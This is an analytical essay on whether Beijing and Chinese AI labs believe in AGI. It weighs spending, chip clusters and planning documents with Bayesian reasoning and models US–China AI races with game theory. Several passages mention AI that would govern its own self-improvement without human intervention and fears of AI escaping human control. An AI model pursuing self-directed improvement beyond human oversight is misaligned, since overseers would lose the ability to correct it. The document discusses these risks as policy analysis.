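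Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has been ambitious for years. Its co-founder Tang Jie has described its work as AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment means keeping superintelligent AI in line with human aims. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight. Thibodeau writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

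Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax has implied that reaching AGI will be hard and slow by comparing it to the Long March, the retreat of 1934–35 that became the party's founding legend.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), says the company's ultimate goal is AGI, which he thinks will be able to do more than 80 per cent of what humans can. Wages make up half of the world's economic output, he reasons, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. Wu values AGI as highly as anyone in Silicon Valley, but he describes it as a market. His argument does not depend on one country winning that whole market or one company reaching AGI months before the rest.

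Other Chinese business leaders are less enthusiastic about AGI. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the best AI is still far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leave the philosophical questions about superhuman existence to the Americans. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist, once called people who believed in AGI "delusional", but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe" in it.

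How much companies talk about AGI also depends on their audience. In 2025 Zhipu co-hosted a contest for people building AI agents, and Qian found no mention of AGI on its website. Some laboratories have worked on self-improvement without using the term. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its own agents' work back into training. It also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that neither laboratory mentioned recursive self-improvement, and that the institute presented its work in terms of the government's AI+ targets.

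### "The Last AI Built by Humans"

That reticence had largely gone by the autumn of 2026. In June, Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. In September, 35 Chinese researchers published "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement", according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported that they came from leading universities and large technology companies.

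One scheme divides the path to self-improving AI into five levels. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper, summarises what appears to be the same scheme. An AI carries out improvements at the lowest level and improves the process of improvement itself at the highest. Thompson describes this fifth level, which Chinese researchers call "L5", as AI that could govern its own self-improvement without human intervention.

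The lower levels are more modest than the paper's title suggests. The robotics paper places its own system on the first three levels. That system improves a stock of skills for robots while the underlying model stays frozen, so a laboratory could report progress in "recursive self-improvement" without having built anything that makes the next model smarter. The fifth level is the one that matters for a race, and a roadmap towards it is evidence of ambition but not of how close anyone is. Tencent's chief AI scientist, quoted by Thibodeau, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", a useful corrective to more dramatic accounts in both countries.

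### The slower route through the physical world

Qian uses statements by company founders, academics and heads of state-backed laboratories to trace the embodied route to AGI, and finds a three-stage loop.

The first is a world model, which takes in images and sound as well as text. It predicts what will happen around it, such as where a cup will land if someone pushes it off a table, while a language model predicts the next word. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. American laboratories build them too, but many Chinese researchers see them as only the brain for the next stage.

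That stage is to give the model a body. The physical world supplies endless data and is more complex than any simulation. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this field in China in the 1980s, expects AI to progress from conversing with people to acting in virtual worlds, and then in the real one. He thinks intelligence develops only when a system can perceive, act and learn from the consequences.

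In the last stage, the AI trains on the results of each action. Wu argues that AI cannot improve itself indefinitely on existing data, because that data contains only what humans have already expressed. An AI working in the physical world could collect new experience, build its own training systems and redesign its own models. Companies and local governments are working towards this. Alibaba and Ant Group have released "brains" for robots, and some local governments pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, partly under human remote control.

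Qian thinks this loop will run far more slowly than the one American executives describe. The theory suits China suspiciously well. If AGI depended on automated coding, China's shortage of advanced chips would be a central weakness, but if it depends on robots, China's factories become an advantage. Qian makes the same point about the American theory, which suits a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing. Convenience doesn't make either theory false, but it is a reason to be more skeptical of both.

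There is no Chinese consensus on the embodied route either. DeepSeek has focused on mathematics and code, natural language, and combining text with images and sound, and shows no clear interest in robots. Zhipu focuses on coding agents. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers embodied AI crucial but thinks that large models will remain the foundation. Qian was surprised by how rarely Chinese researchers presented coding as the key to AGI, but Tang's endorsement of recursive self-improvement and the September paper suggest that this is changing. Chinese laboratories that prefer the slower embodied route could abandon it within months, so a foreign government cannot safely count on that preference to give it extra years.

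### Three readings of the evidence

Many observers still think the gap between the two countries is real. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as useful to a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders don't ask whether each new development means AGI is near. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* extends the argument to companies, which it says compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, by the Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. ChinaTalk, after presenting both sides of its debate, found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The strongest support for this view is AI+ and the absence of AGI from the Work Report.

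Brookings' account fits the government much better than the companies. It treats Liang and Wu as exceptions, but with Tang, Yang and Yan they make five heads of leading Chinese developers who have said they are working towards AGI. The stress on efficiency is also weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories believe, because they would need to be efficient whatever they expected from AGI. Brookings acknowledges that the approach is partly a response to American export controls. The government, too, probably sees AI as more than an aid to industry, since it put a search for paths to AGI in its Five-Year Plan and let the Communist Party's leading journal publish a warning about human survival.

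CSET, the Georgetown research centre, offers a second interpretation. It agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but says that the state is pursuing AGI at the same time and has not played down that pursuit. The state also backs several routes to AGI, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. Chinese scientists see no conflict between useful AI and AGI, because a robot in a factory gathers experience while doing its job. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He told Thompson that these companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American laboratories' work on alignment and security.

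This account explains why the Five-Year Plan puts AGI alongside industrial AI better than it explains why the plan gives AGI so little space. Beijing may also be supporting many routes as a hedge. It might well spread modest sums over several routes if it thought AGI was a remote possibility, but would probably concentrate on the most likely one if it thought AGI was five years away. The theory is also hard to test, because if every warehouse robot counts as a step towards AGI, hardly any Chinese investment in AI could be evidence against it.

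A third group thinks the gap between American and Chinese views is closing, or is now about superintelligence rather than AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. She sees scientists' ideas gradually entering official policy, and the technologies listed in the Five-Year Plan do resemble those the scientists had been proposing. Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies are now convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence. If so, the two countries would still disagree about the stakes, because a company that expects AI to reach human level and then improve gradually would see a great business opportunity, but not a danger to the species or a route to permanent power.

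Some of the companies' statements are hard to fit into this picture. Tang speaks of superintelligence, Wu expects AI to surpass the human knowledge it was trained on, and the title of the September paper refers to an AI that would build all its successors. The *Qiushi* essay fits even less well, because it discusses an intelligence explosion without using the term AGI. That is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a country that had accepted AGI but was reluctant to accept what comes after. The claim that the gap is closing also has a weakness, because it relies mostly on changes in vocabulary, and the Chinese government's main AI policy is still to put AI to use.

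None of the official passages gives a date for AGI or says that the first country to build it would dominate the others. Everything Beijing has published is consistent with a government that fears AI will escape human control and pays for research on several routes to AGI, but doubts that a short lead would be decisive. It is also consistent with a private belief that AGI is close, which China's leaders would have good reason not to announce while the United States controls the supply of the best chips.

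## How to infer a state's beliefs from spending, computing power and plans

Official statements from both governments fit more than one set of beliefs, so many analysts look at behaviour instead. A common argument is that China's government can't believe in AGI, because if it did, it would have built a giant cluster of chips to train it. In early 2025, the sceptical side in ChinaTalk's staged debate pointed out that American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips and nobody in China was. How strongly this suggests disbelief depends on what a government that did believe in AGI would have done with China's supply of chips and money.

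### When a sign is evidence

A sign is evidence about a belief only if believers and doubters would show it at different rates. Imagine 1,000 governments in Beijing's position, 300 of them believers, so the chance that Beijing is a believer starts at 30 per cent. An analyst then learns that Beijing has built no giant training cluster. If governments could buy all the chips they wanted, perhaps only 10 per cent of the believers would have gone without one, compared with 90 per cent of the doubters. That leaves 30 believers and 630 doubters without a cluster, so the estimate falls to about 5 per cent.

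If chips are scarce, most believers will have no giant cluster either. If 80 per cent of them go without, 240 believers remain alongside the same 630 doubters, and the estimate falls only to about 28 per cent. The absence of a cluster should therefore change the analyst's estimate a great deal when chips are plentiful but hardly at all when they are scarce.

Under Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the starting odds, here 3 to 7, by the rate of the observed behaviour among believers divided by the rate among doubters. With free access to chips that ratio is one ninth, and the odds become 1 to 21. With scarce chips it is eight ninths, and the odds become 8 to 21. An analyst who thinks the two cases equally likely would arrive at a probability of about 18 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates, but an analyst who writes down guesses at least has to say what a believer would have done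 differently.

Analysts can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose low spending, small clusters and late models are each three times as common among doubters as among believers. If the signs were independent, seeing all three would cut the estimated chance that a state is a believer from 30 per cent to under 2 per cent. But one shortage of chips could produce all three. If they always occur together, they count as a single sign, and the estimate falls only to about 12.5 per cent.

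Chinese AI developers really are short of computing power. ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider estimated in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much computing power for AI as China. Chinese developers got around American export controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, until Washington tightened the rules in November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Zhipu has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot has warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. Both companies plainly want to train larger models than they can.

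### What companies spend

Spending is the most commonly cited sign of what a state believes about AGI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion in American data centres. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports an even wider gap in private investment. But Chinese companies also earn much less from AI, and the investment bank Jefferies finds that the two countries' cloud companies differ far less in capital spending relative to revenue.

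| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI infrastructure or data centres, 2026 forecast | $139bn | about $800bn | Rhodium Group |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | Stan |
| Cloud companies' capital spending as a share of cloud revenue, four quarters to mid-2026 | 111% | 119% | Jefferies |
| The same spending as a share of all sales, second quarter of 2026 | 25% | 33% | Jefferies |
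| Growth in the same spending, four quarters to mid-2026 | 30% | 76% | Jefferies |

Spending doesn't reliably show what a company believes about AGI. The first two rows alone make the Chinese companies look like doubters, while the third makes them look almost as committed as the Americans. But companies can also spend heavily on AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Jefferies notes that Tencent and Alibaba can recover the cost through better-targeted advertising and shopping recommendations, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

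DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that he is trying to build AGI, yet he told investors, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." If even Liang can't spend as much as an American laboratory, we can infer little about other Chinese developers' beliefs from their low spending.

Tencent's spending also seems to have followed the supply of chips. Rhodium reports that the company spent less in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. In the second quarter of 2026, after supplies had improved, Tencent's investment was nearly three times its level a year earlier, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Tencent's managers may have come to believe in AGI in the meantime, but the change in chip supply is a simpler explanation.

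In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. ChinaTalk's sceptic replied that this came to $17.5 billion a year, when Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Alibaba has since sped up, with capital spending of more than 118 billion yuan in the second and third quarters of 2026 (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years, and an investment that pays for itself that quickly would also appeal to someone who doubts that AGI is near.

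In November 2026 Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term building targets because governments were changing their rules on computing power. Without that explanation, observers could easily have mistaken a cut for a loss of faith in AI.

By May, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had raised its planned 2026 capital spending by at least a quarter (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). By September it was finalising a $29.6 billion loan for AI (Caixin, 2026, *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions*). These are large commitments, but the company made them, not the Chinese government. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argues that market forces drive China's AI industry as much as the state does, and describes companies cutting prices to almost nothing and poaching one another's researchers. Companies competing this hard have to keep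 spending regardless of what the Politburo thinks about AGI.

### What the state pays for

Spending that the state controls is better evidence of its beliefs, provided the state could have spent the money on something else. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year. The money covers chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and it includes loans and insurance, which banks expect to be paid for. A doubter who wanted a modern economy would fund all of these things, and so would a believer. The programme should therefore hardly change an estimate of what the state believes, though ChinaTalk's believer treated it as proof of commitment.

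The industry ministry's projects are more revealing. When the ministry made 通用人工智能 a theme of a funding round, it described projects to build data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. One such data centre would have used about a thousandth of them, so scarcity can't explain the modest target. The ministry evidently did not have an American-style race in mind. But this is evidence of what officials believed before 2025, and events since then may have changed their views.

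A million chips would also have been enough for several clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk's sceptic complained that China had instead spread its chips over many small clusters and left a lot of them underused. Local politics partly explains this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the Stanford DigiChina forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that local governments raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without regard to demand. State-owned companies and government agencies also preferred to keep their own machines. By one official think tank's measure, only about 28 per cent of Chinese computing takes place in the cloud, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

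Beijing did not decide to scatter China's chips, but it let the provinces do so. A central government that expected AGI within three years would probably have overruled them. The scattering is among the strongest signs from that period that Beijing doubted AGI was near, because it shows what China did with the chips it had.

### Licences, secrecy and travel

Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to open it to the public. ChinaTalk's sceptic saw this as proof that China was not racing. But the licence governs public release, and a laboratory can keep training its next model while it waits. The party also has reasons unrelated to AGI to control what chatbots tell the public. And a government might hold back a model because it takes the technology very seriously. Schneider and his host at CFR, Sebastian Mallaby, describe American officials doing this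 in 2026 and treat it as a sign that Washington had begun to take the technology seriously. It would be odd to read the same behaviour as doubt when China does it.

Secrecy tends to push analysts the other way. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, and that this requirement now covered some executives' spouses and children. The measures are not a full travel ban. New rules that took effect the same month let China stop citizens from leaving if they break the law in ways that threaten national or industrial security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

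These restrictions resemble the secrecy around a weapons programme, but they also cover executives at chipmakers. According to Bloomberg, officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced it to undo. A government that saw AI only as a valuable industry would have the same worry. If 90 per cent of believers and 60 per cent of doubters would impose such limits, seeing them would raise the estimated probability of belief from 30 to 39 per cent.

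The limits on people are also hard to reconcile with how freely Chinese companies give away their models. Xi praised this openness in a speech in July 2026, although he also said the technology should be safe and controllable. A government that thought a short lead in AI would decide everything would probably not encourage its companies to share their work with the rest of the world.

### How to read a plan

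Chinese planning documents are worth reading closely, but counting words is a poor way to infer the government's beliefs from them. The jump in mentions of AI between the last two Five-Year Plans shows that AI became a priority, but not what kind of AI the government expects.

Where a term appears is more informative, as AGI's absence from the one-year Work Report showed. The verb used with it also matters. The plan's drafters used "explore" for both AGI and building ultra-large computing clusters. They planned more practical support for robots and other industries of the future. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, lists large demonstration programmes, national testing bases and ways for the state to share investors' risk. Officials who wanted AGI soon would presumably have given it at least as much support.

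The next thing to look for is a budget. China's 2017 AI plan was ambitious, but according to ChinaTalk the "megaproject" that followed spent only $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. State money is more plentiful now. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in Chinese AI, often through funds that steer capital towards industrial goals. But Rhodium expects even more aggressive state investment to stay focused on chips rather than frontier laboratories. Other support follows the same pattern. Some data centres that use Chinese processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, and the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. This spending is weak evidence that the state believes in AGI,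 because a state that doubted AGI would still want Chinese chips for other uses.

Party media then show officials how to understand a policy, as the *People's Daily* did after the Politburo's statement in 2023. In a more recent case, an official party publication warned against investing in data centres without enough demand, as Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reported in November 2026. Someone who expected AGI in two or three years would worry about having too few data centres. But the warning may have been meant for provincial officials who habitually waste money, and someone who expected AGI that soon might also want to stop them from building useless data centres.

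### Talk without building, and building without talk

Analysts who rely on vocabulary can be wrong in both directions. The ministry's projects carried the label 通用人工智能, which an alarmed foreign reader could have translated as "AGI" and taken for a crash programme, but the label covered a few small data centres. Companies also have their own reasons to talk about AGI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave an interview about how AI might reach AGI by learning through a body, and Qian points out that the company sold shares to the public just afterwards. He may well have meant what he said, but he was also speaking to potential investors.

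Conversely, a laboratory that never mentions AGI may still be building something like it. MiniMax presented its AI-written code as a step towards "infinite agent scaling", and the Shanghai Innovation Institute called its system for training on its own agents' work a "self-evolving closed loop". In Qian's judgement, both were attempting what Americans would call recursive self-improvement, but an analyst searching for that phrase in Chinese would have found neither.

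Qian doubts that the laboratories were hiding anything. Someone who doubts AGI would find such work useful too, so these projects aren't evidence that MiniMax or the institute secretly believes in it. They do help in judging what Chinese laboratories can do, which is often a more urgent question.

### The same test for Washington

Companies built the giant clusters that America has and China lacks. If we again start with a 30 per cent chance that the US government believes in AGI, and companies would build such clusters 95 per cent of the time if it did and 85 per cent of the time if it did not, seeing the clusters raises the estimate only to about 32 per cent. Counting the $800 billion as evidence of what Washington believes is the same mistake as attributing ByteDance's loan to the Politburo.

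The spending is better evidence of what the companies believe. Rhodium reports that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and that they borrowed $163 billion in those six months. Their managers must expect AI to earn a great deal. But a company can expect that without expecting AGI, and each of the five also has to worry about what the other four are buying.

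Schneider puts the budget of the US federal centre that tests advanced models at about $10 million a year, a fifth of what he says Britain spends on its equivalent. American companies are investing about 80,000 times the US centre's budget in data centres. Washington can easily afford to spend more on testing, and it surely would if it were convinced that these models were about to decide the country's fate.

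Washington has also changed its mind suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic produced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI safety, began to restrict who could use the most powerful models. Schneider says someone who had read every White House email before Mythos would have found no hint of the reversal. The administration was responding to Mythos's hacking ability, so the reversal doesn't prove that anyone there came to believe in AGI, but it shows how quickly an estimate of a government's beliefs can go out of date. Schneider thinks China's leaders still see AI as a normal technology, and that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos could frighten them too.

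### Signs that would separate belief from constraint

The most useful signs of belief are those that a shortage of chips could not produce. The clearest would be Beijing taking chips from companies and provinces and pooling them in a national project to train a single frontier model. Scarcity strengthens this sign, because a government that believes AGI is near and decisive has the most reason to concentrate its chips when it has few. Suppose such a government would have a 40 per cent chance of doing this within two years, and a government that doubted it would have a 2 per cent chance. If the estimated probability that Beijing believes were 30 per cent, seeing the project would raise it to about 90 per cent. Seeing no such project in that time would lower it only to about 21 per cent, and by less if Beijing could keep the project secret.

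China's existing plans for pooling computing power are for a shared utility rather than a crash programme. In July 2026, officials and engineers presented a national computing grid as a public utility that would make AI computing as easy to use as a light switch (China Daily, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, 2026). Beijing also reportedly wants to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres that run mostly on Chinese chips (Udinmwen, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, 2026). A crash programme would take computing power away from most of the users a utility serves, so analysts should watch who gets priority when the grid is full, and whether factories and hospitals have to wait while one laboratory trains a model.

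Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is another good test of its beliefs about AGI. Brookings reported that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would have bought as many as it could, so the limits were evidence that Beijing doubted AGI, or at least expected it later. By September, however, Rhodium thought that access to the H200 was easing, with shipments since August. Letting in foreign chips even at the expense of Chinese manufacturers would suggest that Beijing believes AGI is near.

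A shift of state money from chipmakers to frontier laboratories would also be telling, because it would sacrifice some long-term self-reliance for faster progress now. An order to stop releasing the best models openly would be weaker evidence, because companies may want to close their models anyway to earn more from them. ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to both rapidly centralise resources and change their public tone. Looking for both is sensible, because either could happen alone for ordinary reasons.

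Chinese doubt about AGI would be easiest to recognise if chips became plentiful and China still built no giant cluster. Chinese developers used to train their models on foreign chips and run them mainly on domestic ones, but Alibaba is now training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to the Chinese business outlet Dingjiao One. The company expects to begin mass-producing a chip three times as powerful in early 2027. If supplies grew enough, the absence of a giant cluster would begin to count as evidence of doubt, as it does in the 5 per cent calculation. That may take a while, because Schneider expects China's disadvantage in computing power to last another five years.

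## Racing models in which the rivals value the prize differently

Knowing exactly what Washington and Beijing believed about AGI would not be enough to predict what they would do, because each government's best choice of how hard to race depends on how hard the other is racing. Game theory is the usual tool for such problems, but the best-known models of an AI race assume that both rivals view the prize the same way. That assumption may be wrong for the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about how AI shifts the balance of power, partly because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

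### Models in which the rivals agree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of the two is certain to build AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets B from using what its rival built. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

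A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If the gain is smaller than c, they face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's choice.

For example, let first place be worth 100 and second place 20, and let x be 30 per cent. Two cautious countries then expect 60 each, and accelerating alone gains a country 16 before subtracting c. If c is 10, either country could get 66 by accelerating alone, but if both accelerate they get 50 each. If c is 25, accelerating alone brings only 51, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other stays cautious. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is closer to the second case. They call it a trust dilemma because they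 expect a race to raise the risks of war and loss of control so much that a state that cares about survival should prefer to cooperate.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, and they list differing perceptions as a possible extension. Keep c at 10 and suppose that one country is a doubter that values first place at only 30. Accelerating alone would gain it 2, so it would stay cautious if the believer did. But the believer accelerates regardless, so the doubter faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does. It expects 13 from staying cautious and 15 from accelerating, so it races too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "cancellation effect," in which a danger that a state would face anyway gives it no reason to wait.

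The doubter joins the race only because accelerating has no downside in the model other than the shared danger. Chips, power stations and researchers are expensive, and if paying for them reduced the doubter's payoff by more than 2, the doubter would leave the believer to race alone.

Timelines matter in another version of the RAND model, in which AGI has some chance of arriving each round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Suppose both countries value the prize at the believer's figures and c is 10, but one gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving each round and the other gives it 5 per cent. If its rival is cautious, the country with the short timeline will stay cautious only if caution earns it at least 2.6 more per round than accelerating would, while the country with the long timeline needs only 0.3 more. A disagreement about dates alone could therefore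 lead one country to race and the other to hold back.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) treats safety as a matter of degree. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. For every team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that with an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

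When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the same reasoning works when enmities differ. The trailing team's enmity, or how much it minds losing, is the one that matters. If a doubter with an enmity of 0.2 is behind by 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. If the leader mistakes this doubter for a believer with an enmity of 0.8, it accepts an unnecessary 75 per cent risk of disaster. If the doubter leads the believer by the same margin, the doubter has to cut its safety to 0.25 to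 stay ahead. In this model, then, Chinese doubt makes the race safer if the United States is ahead and knows about that doubt.

### What the prize is worth to each side

The value a government places on winning can be written as V = p × W × e^(−rT). Here p is the chance that AGI is decisive, W is the value of a decisive lead, T is the number of years until AGI arrives, and r is the yearly rate at which the government discounts future benefits. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a prize ten years away is worth about 61 per cent of the same prize today.

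Suppose a believer values the prize at 100 and a doubter at 25. A disagreement about decisiveness can easily produce this gap, for instance if the believer puts the probability that AGI will be decisive at 60 per cent and the doubter puts it at 15 per cent. A disagreement about dates has to be very large to do the same, unless governments are very impatient. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the doubter would have to expect AGI about 28 years later than the believer. At 20 per cent, a difference of about seven years is enough.

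V measures only how much a government wants to be first, so the formula gives no value to an AGI that is useful but not decisive. A country that came second could get many of the same benefits from such an AGI.

### Four contests

In economists' standard model of a contest, each side chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Neither side gets its money back. If the prize is worth V₁ to side 1 and V₂ to side 2, and they spend x₁ and x₂, side 1 expects to gain V₁ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. It keeps spending until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when x₁ = √(V₁x₂) − x₂. Side 2 chooses its spending the same way. When both sides know both values, side 1 spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)², and swapping the two values gives side 2's spending.

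| What the two sides think | Believer spends | Rival spends | Believer's chance of winning | Believer's expected gain | Rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both value the prize at 100 and know it | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| The rival values it at 25 and both know it | 16 | 4 | 80% | 64 | 1 |
| The rival values it at 25, but the believer thinks 100 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 75 | 0 |
| The rival values it at 100, but the believer thinks 25 | 16 | 24 | 40% | 24 | 36 |

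Each side's expected gain is based on its own valuation of the prize. In the two cases of mistaken belief, one side misjudges its rival, and the rival knows this.

Rivals in this race spend less when they openly disagree about the prize's value. Two believers spend a total of 50, while a believer and a doubter who know each other's views spend 20. The doubter won't spend much on a prize it values little, so the believer can win most of the time while spending less than it would against another believer.

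A believer that mistakes the doubter for another believer spends 25. Any chance of winning would then cost the doubter more than that chance is worth to it, so it spends nothing. The mistake raises the believer's expected gain from 64 to 75. A believer that read the doubter correctly and could commit its money first would also spend 25, so an outsider could not tell from the spending whether the believer had misread the doubter. But the mistake helps the believer only if the doubter anticipates the spending. If the doubter assumes that the believer has read it correctly, it still spends 4, and the believer's expected gain falls to about 61. If the doubter is right about the prize, the believer has spent 25 to win something worth only that much.

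If a believer mistakes a hidden believer for a doubter, it expects to win 80 per cent of the time but actually wins 40 per cent. Its expected gain is only 1 lower than if it had known the truth, because its expected prize falls by 10 but it spends 9 less. The hidden believer gains 36 instead of 25. A state that believes in AGI therefore has a reason to look like a doubter, which is one more reason to be careful about reading Beijing's silence about dates as doubt.

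Real governments are more likely to be unsure how much a rival values the prize than to be simply wrong about it. Suppose the believer thinks its rival is equally likely to value the prize at 25 or at 100, and the rival knows this. The believer then spends about 18, while a doubter spends about 3 and another believer about 24. The first believer wins 86 per cent of the time against a doubter and 43 per cent against another believer. Its spending is closer to the 16 it would spend against a known doubter than to the 25 it would spend against a known believer, so in this contest uncertainty does not lead a state to spend as if its rival were certain to be a believer.

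That result assumes that the loser merely goes without the prize. Suppose instead that a doubter values winning at 25 but expects to lose 75 if its rival wins. The difference between winning and losing is now 100, so the doubter spends as much as a believer would. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore raise spending as much as belief in the prize does. Without that fear, the model cannot produce a spiral in which two doubters arm because each thinks the other is a believer. Two doubters who understand each other spend 6.25 each, but if each thinks it faces a believer, each spends only 4.

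### Disagreement about danger

Governments could also agree about the prize but disagree about how hard it is to avoid a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, much as in the standard contest. The developers can disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power buys, but each knows exactly what the others believe.

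Jensen and colleagues ask which of two developers an outsider should help with cheaper computing power to make a disaster less likely. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the answer depends on how much the two disagree about how expensive safety is. If they disagree enormously, the outsider should help the careful developer, who thinks safety is expensive. Helping the careless developer can be safer if that developer is only somewhat overconfident.

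They find a similar result when developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In many cases it is safer to help the developer who worries less. Competition tempts this developer to cut corners, and a comfortable lead reduces the temptation. If the worried developer gets the help instead, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the worried developer may not be able to make up for the lost safety.

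These results come from calculating the outcome for many combinations of numbers, not from a general proof. They also compare subsidies, whereas American export controls make computing power more expensive for one side, so they don't settle whether those controls make the race safer. But they undermine the common argument that the world must be safer if the more safety-minded country pulls ahead, because that depends on how the other country reacts to falling behind.

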